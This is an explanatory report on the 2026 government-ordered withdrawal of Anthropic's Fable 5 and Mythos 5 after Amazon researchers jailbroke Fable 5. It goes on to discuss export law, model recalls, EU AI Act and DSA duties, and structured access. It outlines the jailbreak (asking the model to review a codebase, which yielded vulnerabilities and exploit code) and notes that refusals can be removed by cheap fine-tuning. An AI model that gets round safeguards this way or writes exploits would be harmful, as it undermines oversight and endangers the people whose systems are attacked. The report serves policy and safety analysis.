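Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets round its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

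*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call he had scheduled on another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

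Events then moved quickly on Friday 12 June (all times are for Washington):

- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them.
- At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.
- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a formal directive from the Commerce Department.
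- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that there was no sign before the ultimatum that the government considered Fable 5 a threat. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account of that morning.

In a letter quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, but did not order Anthropic to close the models to everyone. In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered an engineer in Seattle on a temporary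 work visa as well as one in Paris, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Americans could still have used the models lawfully, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address does not show it, and a company's account may serve hundreds of employees. Suppose 3% of the people who use Claude at American companies are foreign nationals, spread at random. The chance that a company with 100 users has no foreign nationals among them is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If Anthropic had blocked every account with at least one foreign national, it would have shut out about 95% of companies that size.

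### Removal by clouds and resellers

Lutnick addressed his order to Anthropic alone, but other companies also offered the models. AWS had launched Fable 5 both on Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic could itself end access through Claude Platform on AWS, but it had to ask AWS to end access on Bedrock.

AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all Regions. The copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) is marked 1:26 a.m. on 13 June, with no time zone. If that time is in UTC, AWS posted the notice at 9:26 p.m. on 12 June in Washington, about four hours after Anthropic received the directive.

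GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day (GitHub, 2026). Customers of Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry lost access too. None of the routes described for Claude gave customers a copy of the weights, so Anthropic and a few hosts could remove both models worldwide in one evening.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter for restricting the models. The government gave its fullest public explanation in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, testified to a committee of the House of Representatives. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's part in the decision. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the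 department, makes such assessments.

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's response to the jailbreak, calling the company "overly confident". The source believed the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

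Officials may also have had older concerns. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic.

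There was also a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that the report relied on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue. If the older concerns did influence the decision, the jailbreak may have determined when the order was issued more than why.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

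Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Kessler said that these letters, unlike licence applications, do not require review by the State, Defense and Energy departments, and the one sent to Anthropic had no interagency review.

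*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

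The main legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt. Under the regulations, a company can make a "deemed export" inside the United States by releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there. A Fable 5 user receives only an answer, while the weights and source code stay on the host's machines.

The export-control bureau's past practice counts against the government. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators did not think the bureau already had this power.

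The government's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could train a model on Fable 5's answers, a method called distillation, and gain part of what the weights would give it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one.

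The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the question of whether Anthropic released the model, because Anthropic clearly releases each answer. But it would support restrictions on particular answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the models themselves.

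Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. No court ruled on the order, so the Commerce Department could try the same method again.

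### Anthropic's account of the jailbreak

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that withdrawing a model over such a narrow finding would "essentially halt" new releases if the government applied the same standard across the industry.

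Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in that statement, but it did on 30 June, after more than two weeks of work with Amazon and the government. By then, its tests of other models had shown that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

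If these results are right, the Amazon technique gave an attacker almost nothing new. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask.

Both judgements concern one technique. They do not rule out a jailbreak that unlocks the model's more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, while an important product was offline and a stock-market listing was planned.

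CAISI's role makes the government's position harder to assess. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested the safeguards used before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler had pointed to the same centre when a member of Congress asked who assessed the risk. The two statements are compatible if officials thought the model was so capable that even strong safeguards were not enough. That would be a reason to restrict access even if this jailbreak was minor.

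### Amazon's several roles

Amazon was involved in almost every part of the episode. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It sold Fable 5 on Bedrock alongside competing models and was among the first companies to receive Mythos through Project Glasswing. Its researchers found the jailbreak, its chief executive told the government about it, and its cloud business then removed the models. Amazon later helped Anthropic review the evidence and began work with Anthropic, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

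Commentators disagreed about Amazon's motives. Fortune (2026) gave a charitable explanation, that Amazon was alarmed and wanted to keep the government informed, and a cynical one, that it saw Anthropic as a competitor. In an earlier article, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it does not share the details.

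Amazon's commercial incentives were mixed. It lost sales of Fable 5 and put its investment at risk, but a customer who switched to another model on Bedrock would still have paid Amazon. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other laboratories, which suggests that he was not trying to single out Anthropic.

Amazon's report restricted access to Fable 5 far more than its control over Bedrock could have. If AWS had removed the model only from Bedrock, customers could have moved to Google Cloud, Foundry or Anthropic's own service. But the report led the government to act against the developer, which left customers with no other service to move to.

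### How the models returned

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved.

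Although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, this order may make sense because Anthropic and the government could name each organisation that would use Mythos 5. They could not do so for Fable 5, a public product that Anthropic said it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. In return, Anthropic committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic does not meet these commitments or if circumstances change.

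Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked requests. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the model that returned under the same name is slightly less useful to some customers.

Anthropic restored its own services first and promised that the three clouds would follow as quickly as possible. Access through Bedrock returned soon afterwards, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed on 1 July that the model was answering requests there.

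The classifier addressed the jailbreak, but the directive had concerned nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. With no licence requirement, Anthropic did not have to prevent such access. If the department reissued the order and the company still could not check nationality, it would presumably have to block everyone again.

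### What customers lost

Customers had at most a few hours between the directive and the shutdown, compared with the six months' notice that AWS promises before it retires most Bedrock models. They could switch to other Claude models, which the order did not affect. GitHub listed Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as still available in Copilot.

Changing the model's name in a program takes minutes, but checking that the program still works can take much longer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for every tool that might call either model, including those that reached it through an alias or another supplier's product. It also advised them to check their promises to customers, their rules on handling data and any requirement to validate a new model before moving the work to another model.

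Fable 5 had been public for little more than three days, which probably limited the damage. Few companies could have rebuilt an important product around it in that time. Companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model were more exposed, because they could have come to depend on Fable 5 without deciding to.

Legion's lawsuit makes the most specific public claim of harm. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* quotes the company's complaint that each day of the directive disrupted its product and operations. Legion had to show harm to win its case, and it dropped the lawsuit before a court tested the claim.

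Customers abroad faced an additional risk because a foreign government had caused the outage. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. An Italian company running Fable 5 in a European data centre would have lost it at the same time as one using an American data centre, because the order applied to the developer and was based on its users' nationality.

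A fallback model from the same developer would not have helped if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. A second developer's model on the same cloud would protect against such an order, but not against the host closing the customer's account. A customer that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model and has a machine that can run it is protected against both.

### Withdrawals aimed at particular customers

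A government can also withdraw as a customer. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. According to Herrera and Nolan, after the talks failed the Trump administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

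This designation barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models on Pentagon contracts but did not stop Anthropic from serving other customers. A contractor with both military and civilian projects might have had to block Claude for some and keep it for others, even though its cloud account offered the same models for all of them. The customer was responsible for this separation, whereas in June Anthropic and the hosts were.

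Microsoft's action against an Israeli military unit affected even fewer people. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

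Smith said that Microsoft had reviewed its own business records and had not read the customer's content. Those records supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore needed the lead that journalists provided. *The Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands soon after the first article and planned to put them on AWS. Microsoft's control over its own services did not let it stop the customer from taking its data to a competitor.

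Developers can also cut off a business that resells their models. Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, bought it in 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed a date of 12 November, which gave Cursor and its users 76 days to prepare.

Cursor's users had not broken OpenAI's rules. They faced losing OpenAI's models in Cursor because it had a new owner, but they could still use those models through other products. Eleven weeks is enough time for most programmers to try another model, although a company that had standardised on Cursor would also have to change its staff's working habits.

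### WizardLM-2 and the limits of recall

Microsoft researchers published the weights for WizardLM-2, a family of language models, in mid-April 2024 and took them down shortly afterwards. They said they had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a required check of how readily a model produces abusive text. Others had already downloaded the files, and some uploaded copies to Hugging Face under their own accounts, so people can still run the models. Fable 5 was public for much longer, more than three days, but no ordinary customer had a copy when Anthropic switched it off.

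Withdrawing a downloadable model fails if even one person shares the file again. Suppose 1,000 people download a model before its developer removes it, and each has a 0.5% chance of re-uploading it. The chance that nobody re-uploads it is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Removing the model within an hour instead of a day helps only if very few people have downloaded it by then. News of the removal may also make the remaining copies more attractive.

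A developer or hub can still make a recalled model harder to get, as Hugging Face did by blocking GPT-4chan. Once the original files are removed, links break, and programs that fetch the model by name stop working unless they have saved a copy. The hub can also search for re-uploads, but fingerprints match only exact copies, so it has to look for compressed or fine-tuned versions by name, description or structure.

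Hosts can stop running the model on their managed endpoints. This matters most for large models, because few people own machines that can run them. The largest WizardLM-2 model has about 141 billion weights, which take up roughly 70 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each. If every host removed it, someone with an ordinary laptop would lose access, but someone who owned a powerful server or could afford to rent one would not.

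The developer can also stop publishing updates. A downloaded model keeps working, but its user no longer gets corrections, and newer serving software may eventually stop supporting it. This may persuade a business to switch models, but it gives an attacker little reason to, since an old model that writes convincing scam messages will still write them.

The legal risk of keeping a copy of a model depends on its licence. Microsoft had released the WizardLM-2 weights under Apache 2.0, which grants irrevocable permission to use and share them, so people who followed its conditions could lawfully keep their copies. Meta's Llama licences let Meta end the agreement with a user who breaches it, and that user must then delete the model. A large company would probably comply because it has assets and a reputation to lose, but an anonymous user might not.

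An export order like the one against Fable 5 might not apply to a popular open-weight model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that US export rules make an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. Even if the government found another legal basis, it could punish only the people it could identify and reach. It could order a hub to remove the files, but people could keep running copies they had already downloaded.

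## Law: duties of developers, hosts and customers

The European Union has binding rules for companies that develop AI models and for companies that store other people's content. The United States relies mostly on voluntary arrangements and on older laws about exports and computer crime. Neither designed its rules around how models reach users, so a host's duties often depend on how a definition written for another purpose applies to it.

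### Who counts as a model's provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a language model on its "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. This applies whether or not they charge for the model, and wherever they are based.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the duties it enforces. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that many, so most language models in the cloud catalogues probably qualify.

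A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether through an API, a cloud service, a hub or a chatbot. If a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, the developer is the provider. The Commission gives no similar example for a managed endpoint run by a cloud company, but the definition of a provider suggests that the developer is the provider there too. AWS, for example, operates Claude on Bedrock, but it neither developed the model nor had Anthropic develop it on AWS's behalf. A host is the provider of its own models, as Google is of Gemini.

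According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act requires providers to document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk". Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

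Developers need AWS's cooperation to meet their security duty on Bedrock, because AWS owns the infrastructure and developers cannot enter the account that holds their model. If thieves copied the weights of a systemic-risk model from that account, the developer would have to report the theft, but AWS would probably discover it first.

A developer can avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding its model from the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider. Meta's exclusion of European companies from its multimodal Llama models is probably too narrow to exempt it from a provider's duties, because European consumers may still use products that contain these models. The Commission does not discuss a catalogue that only lists an excluded model for European customers.

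### When a customer becomes a provider

A customer who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third as much computing power as training the original.

Training compute is usually proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of weights unchanged, so to cross the threshold the customer would need more than a third as much data as the developer used. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 5 trillion. A hospital that fine-tuned the model on 100,000 reports of 1,000 tokens each would use 100 million tokens, and the threshold is 50,000 times that.

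A customer who cannot find or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. Above the threshold, the customer usually has to document only its own changes. If the original model has systemic risk, the customer also takes on the extra duties for such models.

Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous some changes to a model are. Removing a model's refusals takes little training, so people who upload models altered this way to Hugging Face probably fall far below the one-third threshold. Because that threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that an uploader had significantly changed the systemic risk. It would then have to identify the uploader, who is often anonymous, and show that they supplied the model in the course of a commercial activity,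 as the Act's definition requires.

It can also be unclear who modified the model. The European Commission suggests in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor, for example when someone fine-tunes through an API. A Foundry customer supplies the training examples but cannot download the fine-tuned model, which stays with Microsoft. The footnote covers only the original provider and a "downstream actor", not a host that holds the weights for someone else.

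### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the two sets of documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and share the model freely, though it may include proportionate safety restrictions. Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss-20b, appears to meet these conditions. Meta's Llama licence does not, because the Commission rejects licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users.

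The exemption also requires that the developer not charge for the model. Optional paid services are allowed, so selling gpt-oss-20b on Bedrock should not end its exemption while the free download remains available. A model that people can use only on its developer's paid website would not qualify.

The European Commission accepts that a developer can check users for safety reasons and keep the AI Act's open-source exemption, provided the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But it treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the developer uses the data solely for the model's security. A developer who gates a model on Hugging Face and then sends marketing emails to the people who requested it could lose the exemption.

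### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models and request measures such as recalling a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

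These powers apply to providers, so to remove Claude from Bedrock in Europe, the Commission would presumably go to Anthropic. Anthropic would then ask AWS to end access, as Anthropic did after the American directive on Fable 5.

### Customers who build high-risk systems

A separate part of the AI Act covers finished systems that use a model. It puts the strictest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended to 27 July 2026, a customer can become the provider of such a system in three ways:

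- by putting its own name on an existing high-risk system;
- by substantially modifying one;
- by changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would have to supply documentation, explain known faults and give technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying, for example in its terms, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company could then have the legal duties without the help it needs to meet them.

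The high-risk system's provider also needs a written agreement with the model's supplier, covering the information and technical access the provider requires. The Act exempts suppliers of most open-source components from this duty, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A company that downloads gpt-oss-20b from Hugging Face accepts a licence without negotiating with OpenAI, and it is unclear whether the licence and published documentation would meet the requirement. If the company gets the model from a cloud catalogue, it may also be unclear whether the supplier is the host or the developer.

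CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems until late 2027 or 2028, and that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how responsibilities are divided between suppliers and customers. The guidelines may settle some questions about that division before the rules apply.

### Reporting illegal content to a host

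The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that carry or store other people's information. A hosting service stores information that a user provided, at that user's request. According to *Art. 16 DSA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the article, every hosting service must give people an easy way to report specific items that they consider illegal. A report should explain why the item is illegal and give its exact location, such as a web address. The host must then assess the report and decide what to do.

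A hosting service that also makes users' information available to the public is an online platform and has further duties. Hugging Face seems to be both a hosting service and an online platform. Each of its model pages has an address that a complainant can report, and its staff can remove the page.

It is harder to show that a model file is illegal. Someone who believes that a model has memorised their medical records would have to find a prompt that reveals them, and the hub's staff would have to repeat the test. If a model produces illegal text only when asked, it is debatable whether the file itself is illegal. The DSA defines illegal content broadly, including information that is unlawful "in relation to an activity".

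Gating a model can change the hub's legal status. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), information behind a registration step is still public if the service admits everyone automatically, but not if a person decides whom to admit. Hugging Face lets uploaders choose either method, so it may be an online platform for one gated model and only a hosting service for another.

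The reporting procedure fits a managed endpoint poorly. Bedrock does not store prompts or answers for most models. When AWS does keep them for abuse monitoring, it acts for its own purposes and not at the customer's request. The answers also come from the model, but the DSA's definition covers information that a user provides. Outsiders rarely know that a message came from Bedrock and have no address to report.

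The table applies these definitions to each route. It is an interpretation, not settled law.

| Route | What the host stores for users | How well the reporting procedure fits |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Weights, descriptions and discussions | Well for text on a page, less well for weights |
| Managed endpoint without retention | Nothing after the answer | Poorly |
| Managed endpoint with a fine-tuned model | Training examples and changed weights | It applies, but the public cannot see what to report |
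| Self-deployed model | The customer's files | It applies to the files, but outsiders may see only the customer's application |
| Hosted notebook | The saved notebook | Well if the user has shared the notebook publicly |

Cloud companies remain hosting services even if few people can use the procedure. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, includes them among its examples of hosting services in *Who does the DSA apply to?*. The Act states that a cloud service is not an online platform merely because it provides the storage and computing behind someone else's website.

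### How the EU classified ChatGPT

In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot that users configure and can share. They say users implicitly request this storage because ChatGPT needs it to work as users expect. They would treat ChatGPT as both a search engine and an online platform, but acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether search engines are hosting services.

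The argument is stronger for ChatGPT than for a cloud catalogue, because ChatGPT keeps a history that users can return to. A company that sends a single request to Bedrock doesn't need the request or answer stored there once it has the answer.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, its first such designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. The deadline for compliance is January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

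The designation covers ChatGPT, not every service that uses OpenAI's models. If a shop used the same model through Foundry for a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries, the chatbot would not be a search engine, because it would not search the whole web.

### The US proposal to check cloud customers

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule, would require American cloud infrastructure companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also covers foreign companies that resell American cloud services. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, a cloud company would have to end its relationship with a reseller within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed identified problems. Cloud companies would also have to report when foreign customers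 trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal builds on a 2021 executive order about services, including free and trial ones, on which customers can run software of their choice. It would therefore seem to cover rented machines and hosted notebooks such as Colab. A managed endpoint is less likely to qualify, because the customer sends prompts to a model without installing software. A foreign user might therefore need to prove their identity to run gpt-oss-20b in a notebook but not to call the same model on Bedrock.

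ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the proposal's aim of stopping foreign attackers from exploiting American clouds but considered its measures ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, called customer identification an important step. They recommended delaying the reports on AI training until allied countries had agreed to similar rules, so that it would be harder for customers to avoid the reports by switching to a cloud company in another country.

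Identity checks would not have stopped the Storm-2139 group, because the companies whose keys it stole would have passed them.

The department stopped taking comments on the proposal on 29 April 2024. The proposal does not bind anyone until there is a final rule, and it is unclear whether the department still intends to issue one. The training reports were based on a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the 2021 order still supports the identity checks.

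The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend American export controls to remote access, could also affect companies that rent out chips. These controls can stop a company from shipping an advanced chip to China, but a Chinese customer may be able to rent the same type of chip in a data centre elsewhere. If the bill became law, companies that own or rent out the chips would probably have to check who was using them and, in some cases, obtain a licence.

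### The executive order of June 2026 and state laws

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026), federal agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing their most capable models. The order also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

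The order does not require hosts to verify customers or monitor traffic. A host could take part indirectly, because the framework encourages developers to give "trusted partners" access to new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used older export-control law to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer who judged the risk of government intervention from the new order would have underestimated it.

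States have passed laws of their own. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to companies that train very large models, so it does not cover a host that only offers another company's model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model. State laws may also be vulnerable to federal action. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* links the June order to one from December 2025 that aimed to override state AI laws.

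### If a fine-tuned model helps a fraudster

Suppose a marketing firm deploys gpt-oss-20b through SageMaker JumpStart, fine-tunes it on 50,000 old sales emails and sells it as a writing assistant. The fine-tuning accidentally weakens the model's refusals. A subscriber uses the assistant to write messages that persuade a retired man to send his savings to a fake investment fund. The table compares the duties when the firm, the subscriber and the victim are all in France with the duties when all three are in Ohio, assuming gpt-oss-20b qualifies for the open-source exemption.

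| Party | France | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as developer | A copyright policy and training summary for the original model | Voluntary cooperation with the government on its most capable models |
| AWS, as host | A procedure for reports of illegal content | No duty to verify the firm, and the 2024 proposal covers only foreign customers |
| The marketing firm, as customer | Transparency duties for its writing assistant | General consumer-protection and negligence law |
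| The subscriber, as end user | Criminal liability for fraud | Criminal liability for fraud |

In France, the firm used far too little computing power to become the model's provider, but it is the provider of the writing assistant, which is not a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the Act's transparency rules have applied to such systems since 2 August 2026. For example, people must know when they are dealing with an AI system if this is not obvious. That rule would not have helped the victim, who dealt only with the subscriber.

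No one in this chain had to check whether the fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. OpenAI's duties cover the model it released, AWS did not change that model, and the firm's change was too small to give it a model provider's duties. The firm's contracts may forbid fraud and require it to control its users, but it owes those obligations to AWS and OpenAI, not to the victim.

The AI Act also does not decide who has to compensate him, so in France he would have to rely on other laws. A revised EU directive on product liability covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data rather than money lost to fraud. He could sue the firm for negligence, but would have to show that its carelessness caused his loss. This would be hard to prove because the subscriber could have written similar messages without AI.

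AWS has some protection from liability in the EU. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that a host's exemption depends on whether it knew about the illegal content and whether its role was neutral or active. AWS plays a fairly neutral role when it rents the firm a machine and stores its weights. If AWS ran the model itself on Bedrock, the victim could argue that AWS had helped produce the messages rather than just storing them.

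In Ohio, the victim could sue the firm, AWS or OpenAI under state law. A court would have to decide whether the writing assistant was a defective product, whether the firm should have foreseen the fraud and which company, if any, caused the loss. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from many claims over information that someone else provides. Courts have not settled how far this protection covers text that a service's own model generates.

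On a managed endpoint, AWS's classifiers might have flagged the messages, but neither EU nor American law generally requires AWS to look for fraud in its customers' prompts. The DSA prohibits EU governments from imposing a general monitoring duty on hosts. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but not to search for it. The monitoring on Bedrock, Foundry and Google's catalogue therefore depends mainly on contracts and company policy, and a host could reduce much of it without breaking these laws.

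## Arguments about who should hold control

Because the law leaves most decisions about access and monitoring to companies, researchers disagree about which party should make them. Some favour the developer, some the cloud provider and some the customer, while others favour publishing the weights so that nobody has exclusive control. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and a tension between concentrating power and reducing risk. The four groups of researchers resolve that tension differently.

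### Developer control: structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should let people use a model without giving them a copy. Publishing the weights gives people both a tool and information they can copy, while an online service gives them only the use of the tool.

Shevlane describes two sets of controls. Controls on use limit who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer who doesn't want the model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and refuse those who plan to diagnose patients. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting round these limits by retraining the model or building their own version. Safety training achieves much less if the developer then publishes the weights, because anyone with the skill can undo it.

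Shevlane concluded that developers cannot release just enough information to allow good uses of a model without also allowing harmful ones. For example, researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the code needed to generate text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it.

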